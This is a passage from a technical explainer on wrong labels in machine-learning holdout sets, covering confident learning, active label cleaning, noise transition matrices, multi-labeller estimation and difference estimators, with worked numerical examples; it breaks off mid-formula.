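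*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers the task of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. The leading systems score within a point of one another, so a few per cent of wrong labels can decide their order. After experts changed 211 of 4,917 labels, GPT-5.5's answers newly matched 190 labels and stopped matching five, raising its score by about 3.8 points. However, a panel of language models had chosen which labels the experts would review, which probably favoured corrections that such models agree with.

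In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the recorded error on older benchmarks was genuine. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected errors in the answer keys, then evaluated 24 models and model settings from early 2025 or before.

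| Benchmark | Average recorded errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

A cleanup of 300 GSM8K questions removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. Seven of the 24 models made only one or two genuine errors on the remaining 274 questions. Before the cleanup, faulty questions had added about five errors to the average model's count. If each model had missed a different random selection of the faulty questions, this alone would typically have made two models' counts differ by about three errors, more than the real difference of at most one error between any two of those seven models.

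Developers often stop using a benchmark once scores reach about 95% because they assume the remaining errors are label noise. Vendrow and colleagues found that some of these errors are real model failures. On the cleaned questions, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, except the simplest arithmetic sets. For example, when asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time.

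## Finding and correcting wrong labels in a holdout set

Checking every label in a large dataset takes a lot of work. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) describe seven volunteers who spent about two years reviewing 400,000 scanned documents. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate needs to check far fewer labels, if they choose the right examples.

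### The examples that decide a comparison

As in the earlier comparison of two models, only the examples on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores, even if other labels are wrong. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, express this with a number G for each example:

- G = 1 if only the better model matches the label
- G = −1 if only the worse model matches it
- G = 0 if the models agree

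The average of G over the holdout set is the gap between the two models' accuracies. With more than two classes, G is also 0 when the models disagree and neither matches the label.

A developer can therefore run both models on the holdout set, list the examples where they disagree, and have an expert relabel only those. If the expert is always right, the measured accuracy gap equals the true gap on that set. The earlier pair of models, with true accuracies of 90% and 88%, disagreed on 10% of examples, so a set of 1,000 needs about 100 reviews. With 20% symmetric noise, these reviews cut the chance of choosing the worse model from 11.5% to 2.3%, the same as if all 1,000 labels were correct. Reviewing 100 random examples would cover about ten disagreements, and only about two of those would be mislabelled.

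The expert can stop early once one model has been right on 51 of the 100 disagreements, because the other can no longer catch up. If the better model is right on 60 of them and the expert reviews them in random order, this happens after about 84 reviews on average.

The shortcut works for accuracy but not for every score. F1, for example, depends on the total number of positive examples, including those on which the models agree. The list also grows with the number of candidate models. Ten two-class models that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes all agree on only 35% of examples. Real models share more of their mistakes, which shortens the list, and a developer can drop the clearly weaker models first.

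Reviewing only the disagreements also leaves many wrong labels in place, so the models' scores remain inaccurate even though the gap between them is right. A developer who wants a cleaner set for later use has to search for the wrong labels directly.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method for finding likely label errors, and they released it as a free software package, Cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities:

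1. Split the data into parts, four in their experiments. Predict the class probabilities for each part with a model trained on the others, because a model that has seen an example may simply repeat its label.
2. For each class, take all examples recorded as that class and average the probability that the model gives to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out.
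4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded and assigned class.
5. Scale each row of counts to match the number of examples with that recorded label, then divide by the size of the dataset. The result is an estimate of the joint table, which gives the share of examples with each combination of recorded and true label.
6. Add up the entries where the two labels differ to estimate the number of errors, and flag that many examples. Start with those where the probability of the recorded label is furthest below that of the most probable other class.

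Suppose the thresholds are 80% for dogs and 70% for wolves, and the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 65% probability of being a wolf. The photograph is left out of the count because 65% is below the wolf threshold. The model rates "wolf" as the more likely label, but with a lower probability than it gives a typical photograph labelled "wolf". Having a separate threshold for each class adjusts for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another.

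| Recorded label | Assigned to dog | Assigned to wolf | Left out | Total | Estimated true dogs | Estimated true wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 380 | 20 | 200 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Wolf | 50 | 200 | 150 | 400 | 80 | 320 |

Among the 400 photographs labelled "dog" that reached a threshold, 5% were counted as wolves, so the method estimates that 5% of all 600 photographs labelled "dog" are wolves. The same step gives an estimate that 20% of the 400 photographs labelled "wolf" are dogs. In the joint table, the correctly labelled shares are 0.57 for dogs and 0.32 for wolves. The mislabelled shares are 0.03 for wolves labelled "dog" and 0.08 for dogs labelled "wolf", which add up to an estimated noise rate of 11%, so the method flags 110 photographs. A photograph labelled "wolf" with a 2% probability of being a wolf ranks near the top of the list, because that probability is 96 points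 lower than the 98% for "dog".

The table also gives the noise transition matrix. Of the estimated 650 true dogs, 80 (12.3%) are recorded as wolves. Of the 350 true wolves, 30 (8.6%) are recorded as dogs.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method can find every error exactly. The proof assumes that the noise is class-conditional, that each label is more common in its own class than in any other, and that errors in the model's probabilities never push them across a threshold. These assumptions hold only roughly for real data and models.

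### Why people have to check the flags

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an average of only 51% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. On ImageNet, automatically replacing the flagged labels would have fixed the 1,428 for which most of the workers who reviewed them preferred the model's alternative, but it would also have overwritten 2,524 that the workers accepted. For the remaining images, workers said both labels applied, said neither did, or could not agree.

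Many false flags come from unusual examples with correct labels, such as a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine or an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit. Some of the human corrections were also wrong, including a few on which all five workers agreed.

Flagging correct labels as wrong is a bigger problem when most labels are right. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports how Cleanlab performed on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, with different shares of wrong labels.

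| Wrong labels | Share of wrong labels flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.4% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 84.8% | 39.7% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 57.4% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 72.9% |

These figures imply that false flags made up 12% to 13% of all images at every noise rate, while the number of correct flags rose with the noise. On a holdout set with few errors, reviewers will therefore spend most of their time confirming correct labels. They still save work, because at 5% noise they would find 83% of the errors by checking about 16% of the images. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, more than 95% of flags were correct at every noise rate.

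### Active label cleaning

Some labels also take longer to correct than others. Annotators agree quickly on a clear photograph with a wrong label, but may need many opinions on a blurred one. The procedure that Bernhardt and colleagues call active label cleaning takes this into account. It gives each example a priority score:

score = cross-entropy of the recorded label − entropy of the prediction

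When an example has a single recorded label, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label, so it is high when the label looks wrong. The entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is high when the probability is spread over several classes.

Suppose two photographs are labelled "wolf", and the model gives that label a probability of 5% for both. It gives "dog" 95% for the first photograph, and "dog" 50% and "fox" 45% for the second. The cross-entropy is 3.00 in both cases, but the entropies are 0.20 and 0.86, so subtracting the entropy gives scores of 2.80 and 2.14. The first photograph has priority because annotators will probably settle it sooner.

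The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels, preferably with a method that resists label noise.
2. Choose the example with the highest score among those not yet reviewed.
3. Collect new labels for it, one annotator at a time, until one class has more votes than any other. The original label counts as one vote.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, updating the model with the corrected labels at regular intervals.

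A correct label thus needs only one confirming vote, while a wrong one needs at least two votes against it.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this loop on CIFAR10H and on 26,684 chest X-rays, with initial noise rates of 15% and about 13%. They drew the new labels for each image from an estimate of how real annotators would label it. Reaching 90% correct labels took 2.5 times fewer new labels with even their simplest model than with random review on CIFAR10H, and three times fewer on the X-rays. These savings apply to modest improvements, since at least 85% of the labels in each dataset were already correct.

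The entropy term mattered less on the X-rays, and Bernhardt and colleagues suspect this is because the X-ray dataset has only two classes. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because with two classes both terms depend on the same probability. Subtracting the entropy does not change the order of examples whose recorded label has a probability below about 78%, which includes all the suspicious ones.

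They also tried an active learning score, which is used to find the examples most useful for training a model. It improved the trained classifier's accuracy about as much but corrected far fewer labels, because the examples a model is uncertain about are often labelled correctly.

The loop also helped with the reversal described earlier, where a self-supervised model outscored a better co-teaching model on labels with 40% instance-dependent noise.

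| Validation labels | Co-teaching | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After relabelling 10% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| All correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |

Relabelling 5,000 images (10%) left the models nearly tied. After 20%, the better model led by 0.6 points, still far below the true gap of 4.1. Of the first 5,000 images chosen for review, 87% were mislabelled, compared with 97.5% under symmetric noise, so errors that depend on the image were harder to find. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before correcting any training labels.

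### Which detector works best

Published comparisons of detectors disagree, partly because they measure different things. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors on images, text, tables and time series, with artificial errors in up to 40% of the labels. SimiFeat, which compares each example's label with those of the most similar examples, did best overall, and confident learning did worst. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, SimiFeat scored 76.7% and confident learning scored 45.6%. All the detectors had more trouble with class-conditional and instance-dependent errors than with simpler kinds.

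The score in this benchmark is an average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong labels and one for recognising correct ones, weighted by how common each kind of label is. This favours detectors that flag few labels. At the noise rates used (2%, 10% and 40%), a detector that never flagged anything would average 75.8%. A detector called AUM came within half a point of that on 13 of the 16 datasets with symmetric noise. Confident learning flags more labels and so loses more points for false alarms. If people will review the flags, a false alarm takes only a little of their time, so a low score on this benchmark matters less.

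*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) uses a measure closer to a developer's problem. Each detector may flag only as many examples as there are wrong labels, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. If 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong and a detector misses a quarter of the errors, reviewing its 2,000 flags and correcting the errors found lowers the noise rate to 5%.

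No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averages a model's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. This works even on examples the model trained on, because the average includes early epochs, before the model has memorised the wrong labels. Most methods, with the exception of confident learning, did better with these averages than with cross-validation, and averaging needs only one round of training.

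*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a more favourable result for confident learning, which it compares with a new audit that needs only a trained model. On CIFAR-10, the two methods separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well, and at least 92% of the labels each one flagged were wrong. Both were less reliable at estimating how many labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled 41.3% of the images, confident learning estimated 34.7% and the audit 19.2%. A low estimate from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a holdout set is clean.

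### Language models as reviewers

Language models can find errors that a classifier trained on the same labels would miss, because they have also learned from other data. Land analysed many models' answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Of the questions this flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The share was 95% among the 200 most suspicious questions.

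The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with. SALUS caught 86% of the errors in BIRD and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct annotations. At these rates, about 85% of its flags should be correct when 37% of annotations are wrong, as in BIRD, but only 23% when 3% are wrong.

If most language models give the same wrong answer, a correct label will look like an error, and a developer who accepts their answer will favour candidate models that make the same mistake. People therefore also have to check the labels that language models flag.

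### Errors that detectors miss

A detector based on a model trained on the noisy labels can learn the annotators' mistakes. In the earlier example, annotators labelled 80% of huskies as wolves. A model trained on these labels will give a typical husky about an 80% probability of being a wolf. The detector can then flag the few huskies correctly labelled "dog" and miss the ones wrongly labelled "wolf".

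Larson and Leach found a similar case in RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents in 16 categories such as letters, memos and advertisements. Its test set includes 54 copies of a notice that an image is not available online. Forty-three are labelled as advertisements and 11 as something else, though the notice belongs in none of the categories. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy as an advertisement. A detector built on any of them would tend to flag the 11 other labels as errors and accept the 43 advertisement labels.

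About 10.5% of the labels in the collection are wrong, and the rate for letters is 31%. Most of the relabelled letters (84%) are really memos. The collection's makers never published category definitions, so the same confusions recur in the training, validation and test data. Larson and Leach conclude that only human review can establish the error rate in such a dataset.

Human reviewers also miss patterns. An earlier review of 16,000 training documents estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong, while the full review found 9.0%, not counting documents that fit several categories. Larson and Leach suggest that some inconsistencies become visible only when reviewers see a whole category. For example, press releases appear under both news articles and presentations.

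### When a candidate chooses what to review

A model used to flag labels for review can gain an advantage on the whole holdout set, as well as on the corrected images as in the ImageNet study. Suppose a holdout set has 1,000 examples in two classes, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Models A and B are both 90% accurate, and their mistakes are independent of each other and of the label errors. The developer reviews every example where A disagrees with the label.

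| | Before review | After review | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Model B | 82.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

The reviewers correct the 90 wrong labels that A's predictions differed from but never see the ten that they matched, so A scores 100 out of 100 on the mislabelled examples. B was also right on 90 of them but scores only 82, because the review left wrong labels on about nine examples that B got right.

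This review covers 180 examples. On average, A and B also disagree with each other on 180 examples, so reviewing those instead would take the same amount of work. Both models would then score 82%, which is too low, but they would be correctly tied. Reviewing the 270 examples on which at least one model disagrees with the label would bring both scores to 90.1%.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend selecting labels for review with a model that is not one of those being ranked and is ideally trained only on the test set, so that it does not carry over errors from the training data. In their own ranking experiment, however, they used a self-supervised model trained on the ranked models' training data. They also suggest combining several different kinds of model, because these are less likely to make the same mistakes.

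Reviewers can also introduce bias if they see a model's answer and tend to accept it. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding which answer came from which model and which was the recorded label. The developer can also check a random sample of unflagged examples to estimate how many errors the selection missed.

### More labels or cleaner labels

Benchmark makers often collect several labels for each example and keep the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt show that this is usually wasteful if the aim is to find the better of two classifiers. For a two-class task with a fixed total number of noisy labels, they compare labeling many examples once with labeling fewer examples three or more times and taking the majority vote. They prove that one label per example gives the best chance of choosing the better classifier when the total number of labels is sufficiently large.

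For the same number of labels, labeling more examples once helps a comparison of two models more than taking a vote of three labels on each example. If each label is right with probability q, single labels shrink the expected gap between the models to 2q − 1 times its true size. A vote of three multiplies that gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many examples reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is always the larger gain.

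For the models with 90% and 88% accuracy and 20% noise, a budget of 3,000 labels gives these results:

| Use of 3,000 labels | Noise rate | Expected gap | Standard error | Chance of choosing the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, one label each | 20% | 1.2 points | 0.58 points | 1.9% |
| 1,000 examples, three labels each | 10.4% | 1.6 points | 1.0 points | 5.6% |

The theorem covers test sets built without knowledge of the models. A developer who already has both models and plenty of unlabelled data can compare the models much more reliably by collecting labels only for examples where their predictions differ. Even 1,000 noisy labels on these examples would reduce the chance of choosing the worse model to less than one in 10,000.

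The proof needs three further assumptions:

- Labels are independent of one another, and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every example.
- Among the examples on which the models disagree, labels are at least as accurate where the better model is right as where the worse one is.
- The accuracy of labels does not vary between examples in a way that makes voting especially helpful to the better model.

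Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for the simplest case, with independent errors, and found no exception. The result does not cover tasks with more than two classes or the measurement of a single model's accuracy.

It also assumes that new examples cost nothing. At 20% noise, a vote of three is better when obtaining an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. This may be true of medical scans of patients with a rare disease, for instance.

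The second assumption fails when the better model's lead comes from difficult examples that annotators often mislabel. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of examples, and 60% of those have correct labels. Only the worse model is right on another 4%, and 90% of those have correct labels. The better model's expected measured lead is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 percentage points, so the worse model is expected to rank first, and adding examples makes that ranking more certain. Majority votes can restore the right order, but they need about 23 labels per example. Having one expert review the examples where the models disagree costs far less, provided the expert can label them correctly.

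Voting makes the husky labels worse. If 80% of annotators call a husky a wolf, a majority vote of three does so 90% of the time, and the overfitted model's false lead grows from 3 points to 4. The developer needs to give the annotators better instructions or find annotators who can recognise huskies. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to find out where annotators disagree and improve the instructions, and then labelling the full set once. This pilot may still miss a mistake that nearly every annotator makes, unless an expert also checks the sample.

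## Estimating true accuracy without relabelling everything

A developer can also correct the scores without correcting the labels. They cannot tell how wrong the recorded labels are from those labels alone. Every correction therefore needs some outside knowledge, such as the labelling error rates for each class, an assumption about how labellers' mistakes are related, or a small sample of correct labels.

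### Backward correction

A developer who knows the noise transition matrix can adjust the loss assigned to each match or mismatch between prediction and label so that the average loss on noisy labels equals the true loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls this backward correction. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues developed it for training but also used it to check their networks on noisy validation data.

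For a given prediction, let ℓ(j) be the loss if the label is j. For plain error, that is 0 if the prediction is j and 1 otherwise. The corrected losses ℓ*(j) must have the right average for every true class i:

the sum over j of T(i, j) × ℓ*(j) = ℓ(i)

This gives one equation and one unknown per class, and if T is invertible, the solution is ℓ* = T⁻¹ℓ. The average is then correct for every prediction on every input, and therefore for every model.

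In the earlier example, annotators label 40% of class 1 as class 0 and never mislabel class 0. Suppose a model predicts class 1. If the true class is 0, the prediction is wrong and the label is always 0, so ℓ*(0) must be 1. If the true class is 1, the prediction is correct, so the average loss, 0.4 × ℓ*(0) + 0.6 × ℓ*(1), must be 0, which makes ℓ*(1) equal to −2/3. For a prediction of class 0, the same steps give ℓ*(0) = 0 and ℓ*(1) = 5/3. The table applies these losses to the robust model, which classifies 95% of class 1 and 80% of class 0 correctly, and to the other model, which classifies 60% of class 1 and 95% of class 0 correctly.

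| Prediction | Recorded label | Corrected loss | Share of examples, robust model | Share of examples, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.0% | 55.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 5/3 | 1.5% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 29.0% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 28.5% | 18.0% |

The negative loss compensates for penalties on correct predictions. Of every 100 examples of class 1, 40 are mislabelled as 0, so a model that classifies them correctly appears to be wrong.

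The robust model's average corrected loss is 0.015 × 5/3 + 0.29 − 0.285 × 2/3 = 0.125, and the other model's is 0.12 × 5/3 + 0.145 − 0.18 × 2/3 = 0.225. Their corrected accuracies are therefore 87.5% and 77.5%, which match their true accuracies. On the recorded labels, the robust model had scored lower, at 69.5% against the other model's 73.5%.

The correction works for any loss that is an average over examples. It would also restore the order in the earlier example where 10% symmetric noise reversed a ranking by log loss. Patrini and colleagues propose a forward correction as well, which multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by the matrix. They prove only that the best possible model stays the same, so forward correction is not guaranteed to rank two imperfect models correctly.

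### When the matrix is nearly singular

A matrix without an inverse is called singular. In the example, the matrix is singular if annotators label all of class 1 as class 0, since the labels then contain no information. If they label almost all of class 1 as class 0, the inverse exists but has very large entries, so a few examples can determine the result of the comparison.

Suppose annotators label a share m of class 1 examples as 0. Each example on which the two models disagree then moves the corrected gap by (1 + m)/(1 − m) if it is labelled 1, and by 1 if it is labelled 0. The next table assumes 1,000 examples and two models whose mistakes are independent within each class. The true gap is always 10 points.

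| Share of class 1 labelled as class 0 | Weight of a disagreement on label 1 | Standard error of the corrected gap | Chance of choosing the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.8 points | Under 0.01% |
| 40% | 2.3 | 2.9 points | 0.03% |
| 80% | 9 | 6.0 points | 5% |
| 90% | 19 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| 95% | 39 | 12.6 points | 21% |

Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the matrix with the identity matrix, which represents perfect labels, before inverting it. Mixing makes the result more stable, but it assumes a lower noise rate than the real one. For example, mixing the two in equal parts would turn a miss rate of 40% into 20%.

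### When the matrix is wrong

Correcting with the wrong matrix can leave a reversal in place or create a new one. If the developer in the example assumes that annotators miss 10% of class 1 when they actually miss 40%, the robust model still trails by 1.7 points after correction. It takes the lead only if the assumed rate is above 16%.

Overestimating the miss rate favours models that do well on class 1. Suppose one model has hit rates of 90% on class 1 and 80% on class 0, and a second has 80% and 95%. The second has the higher true accuracy, 87.5% against 85%, and the recorded labels also rank it first. But if the developer assumes a miss rate of 60%, the corrected scores put the first model ahead by 2.5 points.

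Knowing only the overall noise rate does not help correct the ranking. In the example the rate is 20%, and a developer who treats the noise as symmetric would subtract one constant from both scores and divide both by another, which leaves the models in the same order.

### Estimating the matrix

Confident learning, described earlier, estimates the matrix by counting confident predictions. Another common method uses anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. A classifier trained on noisy labels learns to predict the recorded label. If it assigns a 60% probability of the label "spam" to a message that is certainly spam, then annotators presumably label 60% of spam correctly. To find an anchor point for each class, Patrini and colleagues take the input with the highest, or nearly the highest, predicted probability for that class.

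This method depends on the classifier's probability for a single input. If an overconfident network gives the anchor message a 95% probability of being labelled "spam", the estimated miss rate is 5%, which is too low to restore the order in the example. The data may also contain no real anchor point. If even the clearest message has only a 75% chance of being spam, its probability of being labelled "spam" is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, so the estimated miss rate is 55%. That is high enough to reverse the order of the second pair of models, which changes at 52%.

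Patrini and colleagues measured how much poor estimates of the noise matrix harm training. On CIFAR-100, with 60% of labels changed to a related class, forward correction reached an accuracy of 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one. Training without correction reached 17.1%.

A newer method, by de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replaces the single anchor point with a group of examples:

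1. Split the noisy data in half.
2. For each class, use the first half to train a model that scores how likely an example is to carry that label.
3. In the second half, select a group of top-scoring examples in which that label is as common as possible, subject to a minimum group size.
4. Use the shares of the recorded labels in this group as the estimates for that class.

The group does not have to be pure. If 97% of the selected messages are really spam and annotators miss 40% of spam, 58.2% of the group carries the label "spam", so the estimated miss rate is 41.8%. A smaller group is usually purer, but chance affects its label shares more. De Juan and colleagues prove limits on the error for a finite sample, which they believe are the first for this problem. In their tests on images of letters and digits, their method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's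 error levelled off. Their method needs separate models for every class and may work poorly for rare classes.

A developer with some correct labels can estimate the miss rate by counting. If an expert identifies 100 random spam messages and 40 of them have the wrong label, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rank both pairs of models correctly.

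### Why one matrix is not enough for instance-dependent noise

Suppose 60% of a set of very similar blurred photographs are labelled "wolf" and the rest "dog". They could all be wolves, with 40% of the labels wrong, or all dogs, with 60% wrong. The labels fit both explanations. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that if every input can have its own transition matrix, noisy data cannot determine these matrices without further assumptions.

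Using an average matrix can make the ranking worse. In the earlier collection of photographs, half are sharp and correctly labelled, and half are blurred and have 40% symmetric label noise. The average matrix is symmetric, with a noise rate of 20%.

| | True accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Corrected with the average matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Second model | 85% | 77% | 95% |

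The correction widens the second model's false lead from 3 points to 5. A developer who could separate the sharp photographs from the blurred ones and knew the noise rate in each group could correct each group separately and get the right result. In practice, the features that make an example hard to label are rarely so easy to identify.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports that training methods based on an estimated matrix performed much worse under instance-dependent noise than under symmetric noise. Even with symmetric noise, the estimates became much less accurate once more than half the labels were wrong.

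### Several labellers of unknown accuracy

If several people label the same examples, their agreement contains information about their accuracy. Su traces the standard method to Dawid and Skene, who used it in 1979 to combine the observations of clinicians who disagreed about patients. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, apply it to classifiers by treating each one as another labeller. The method alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the labellers' error rates:

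1. Start with a guess for each example, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each labeller assigns each label to each true class.
3. Use these rates, and the frequency of each class, to update the guesses. More accurate labellers now have more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The model assumes conditional independence, which means that among examples of the same true class, one labeller's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A case with two classes shows why this matters. If two labellers are right at rates a₁ and a₂ on both classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

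2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three labellers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of the examples, each product is 0.36, so 2a − 1 is 0.6 and each labeller is 80% accurate. (The equations also allow all three to be 20% accurate, so the developer has to assume that they are better than chance.)

### When a model shares a labeller's mistakes

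Suppose two of the three labellers are annotators and the third is the model under test. All three are 80% accurate, but the model has learned some of the first annotator's habits. If their mistakes were independent, the model and that annotator would both be wrong on 4% of the examples. Instead, they are both wrong on 10%, which raises their agreement from 68% to 80%.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
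|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 88.7% |
| First annotator | 80% | 88.7% |
| Second annotator | 80% | 73.2% |

The method counts the shared mistakes as evidence that the model and the first annotator are right, and lowers the second annotator's estimated accuracy because they disagree. If a rival model is 85% accurate and makes independent mistakes, the same calculation gives it 85%, so it ranks below the worse model, whose estimate is inflated.

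The error is larger with a single annotator. If the developer knows that the first annotator is wrong 20% of the time and assumes independence, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.80 − 0.20)/0.60, or 100%.

Su's own method also depends on this assumption. It starts from a model of the labellers' errors and estimates a classifier's accuracy without choosing a correct label for each example. For every example, it calculates the probability that each class is the true one from the recorded labels and the classifier's prediction. It then uses these probabilities to update its estimate of the classifier's performance, and repeats. With two equally common classes, one annotator with a 20% error rate, and a classifier that matches 74% of the labels, the estimated accuracy starts at 50%, rises to 64%, 73% and 78% in the first three rounds, and eventually approaches 90%. The method also gives a range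 of plausible values, and it covers precision, recall and F1.

Su acknowledges that independence may be a strong assumption, but defends it by arguing that a classifier usually makes its predictions without access to the recorded labels. The classifier could still have learned the same mistakes from its training set. Su's experiments used labellers whose errors were independent. Su also cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, in which estimates that assume independence became less reliable as the labellers grew more dependent.

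Jung and Lease tested several such methods on ten classifiers from a 2011 competition in judging whether documents were relevant to a search. They compared the estimated scores with scores based on 1,000 expert labels. Estimates made from the classifiers' outputs alone correlated strongly with the expert scores for three of four measures. Adding crowd workers' labels did not significantly improve these correlations, but it did improve the ranking. Scoring the classifiers directly on the crowd labels worked better than using those labels to train a method for combining the classifiers' outputs.

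### Spam filters that were more accurate than their labels

Cormack and Kołcz had to score spam filters that made fewer mistakes than the people who had labelled the messages. Each of the 80,476 emails in their main dataset had two labels from different web users and a third assigned carefully by the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. The two sets of user labels disagreed on 10% of messages, from which Cormack and Kołcz infer a random error rate of about 5% in each set.

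Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on one set of user labels. The best was a support vector machine, a type of classifier, with a setting that made it less sensitive to individual training examples. It disagreed with the second set of user labels on 6.8% of messages and with the organisers' labels on 1.8%. Where the filter and the organisers disagreed, Cormack and Kołcz checked which of them the second set of user labels matched. It matched the filter significantly more often. If the correct label is the one that most users would choose, the filter was more accurate than the organisers, even though about 5% of its training labels were wrong.

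The referee can have a high error rate, as long as it is right more often than not and does not favour one side. Cormack and Kołcz compared every pair of filters this way and ranked the filters by the results. The rankings from the three sets of labels had a few differences, none of them statistically significant. The same filter came first in all three. A version of it with the original setting, which follows individual training examples more closely, came last.

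The ranking by AUC was less stable. The best filter ranked only eighth or ninth of the 17 on the organisers' labels and on one set of user labels. Class-conditional noise would not change the AUC ranking, so the errors probably depended on the content of the messages.

To get better labels without more human work, Cormack and Kołcz combined all the filters' outputs into a new set of labels. Against these labels, the best filter had an error rate of 0.85% and also ranked first by AUC. On a second dataset of 198,574 messages, the combined labels lowered the measured error rates of all 11 filters but did not change their order by average error rate.

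Cormack and Kołcz warn that the combined labels may partly reflect "group think", since all the filters used only the text of the messages and could make the same mistakes. They suggest checking for this with independent human labels.

### Adding a small sample of correct labels

A small random sample of correct labels removes the need for any assumption about how the errors arise. Dorner and Hardt's number G is 1 if only the first model matches the correct label, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Let g be the same number for the recorded label. Since G = g + (G − g), a developer can estimate the two parts separately:

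estimated true gap = average of g on many noisy examples + average of G − g on the clean sample

This is known as a difference estimator. The first average is precise but may be biased, and the second measures the bias. If the clean sample is random and its labels are correct, the sum is right on average, even if every label error favours the same model. With N noisy examples and a separate clean sample of n,

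standard error = √(variance of g/N + variance of (G − g)/n)

For example, two models might have true accuracies of 90% and 88% on 22,000 photographs in two classes. The better model alone is right on 6% of the photographs, and the worse model alone is right on 4%. The annotators made the same mistake as the worse model on a quarter of that 6%, but labelled the 4% correctly. The better model alone therefore matches the recorded label on 4.5% of all the photographs, and the worse model alone does on 5.5%. An expert checks 2,000 photographs chosen at random, and the developer uses the recorded labels for the other 20,000.

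| Labels used | Expected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 recorded labels | −1.0 points | 0.22 points |
| 2,000 correct labels | +2.0 points | 0.71 points |
| Both, with the difference estimator | +2.0 points | 0.59 points |
| Both, with the best weight | +2.0 points | 0.52 points |

The recorded labels alone would almost certainly rank the worse model first. The clean sample shows that the recorded labels understate the better model's lead by 3 points on average, and adding 3 to the recorded gap of −1 gives the true gap of 2 points. Reaching a standard error of 0.59 points with correct labels alone would take about 2,900 of them.

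The noisy labels add precision only if they are fairly accurate where the models disagree. With two classes, G − g is 2 or −2 whenever such a label is wrong, so the difference estimator is more precise than the clean sample alone only if fewer than about a quarter of those labels are wrong. The share is 15% in the example but 80% in the earlier example with huskies, and in that case the developer would do better to ignore the recorded labels.

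The last row of the table avoids this problem by giving the recorded labels an adjustable weight λ:

estimated true gap = average of G on the clean sample + λ × (average of g on the noisy examples − average of g on the clean sample)

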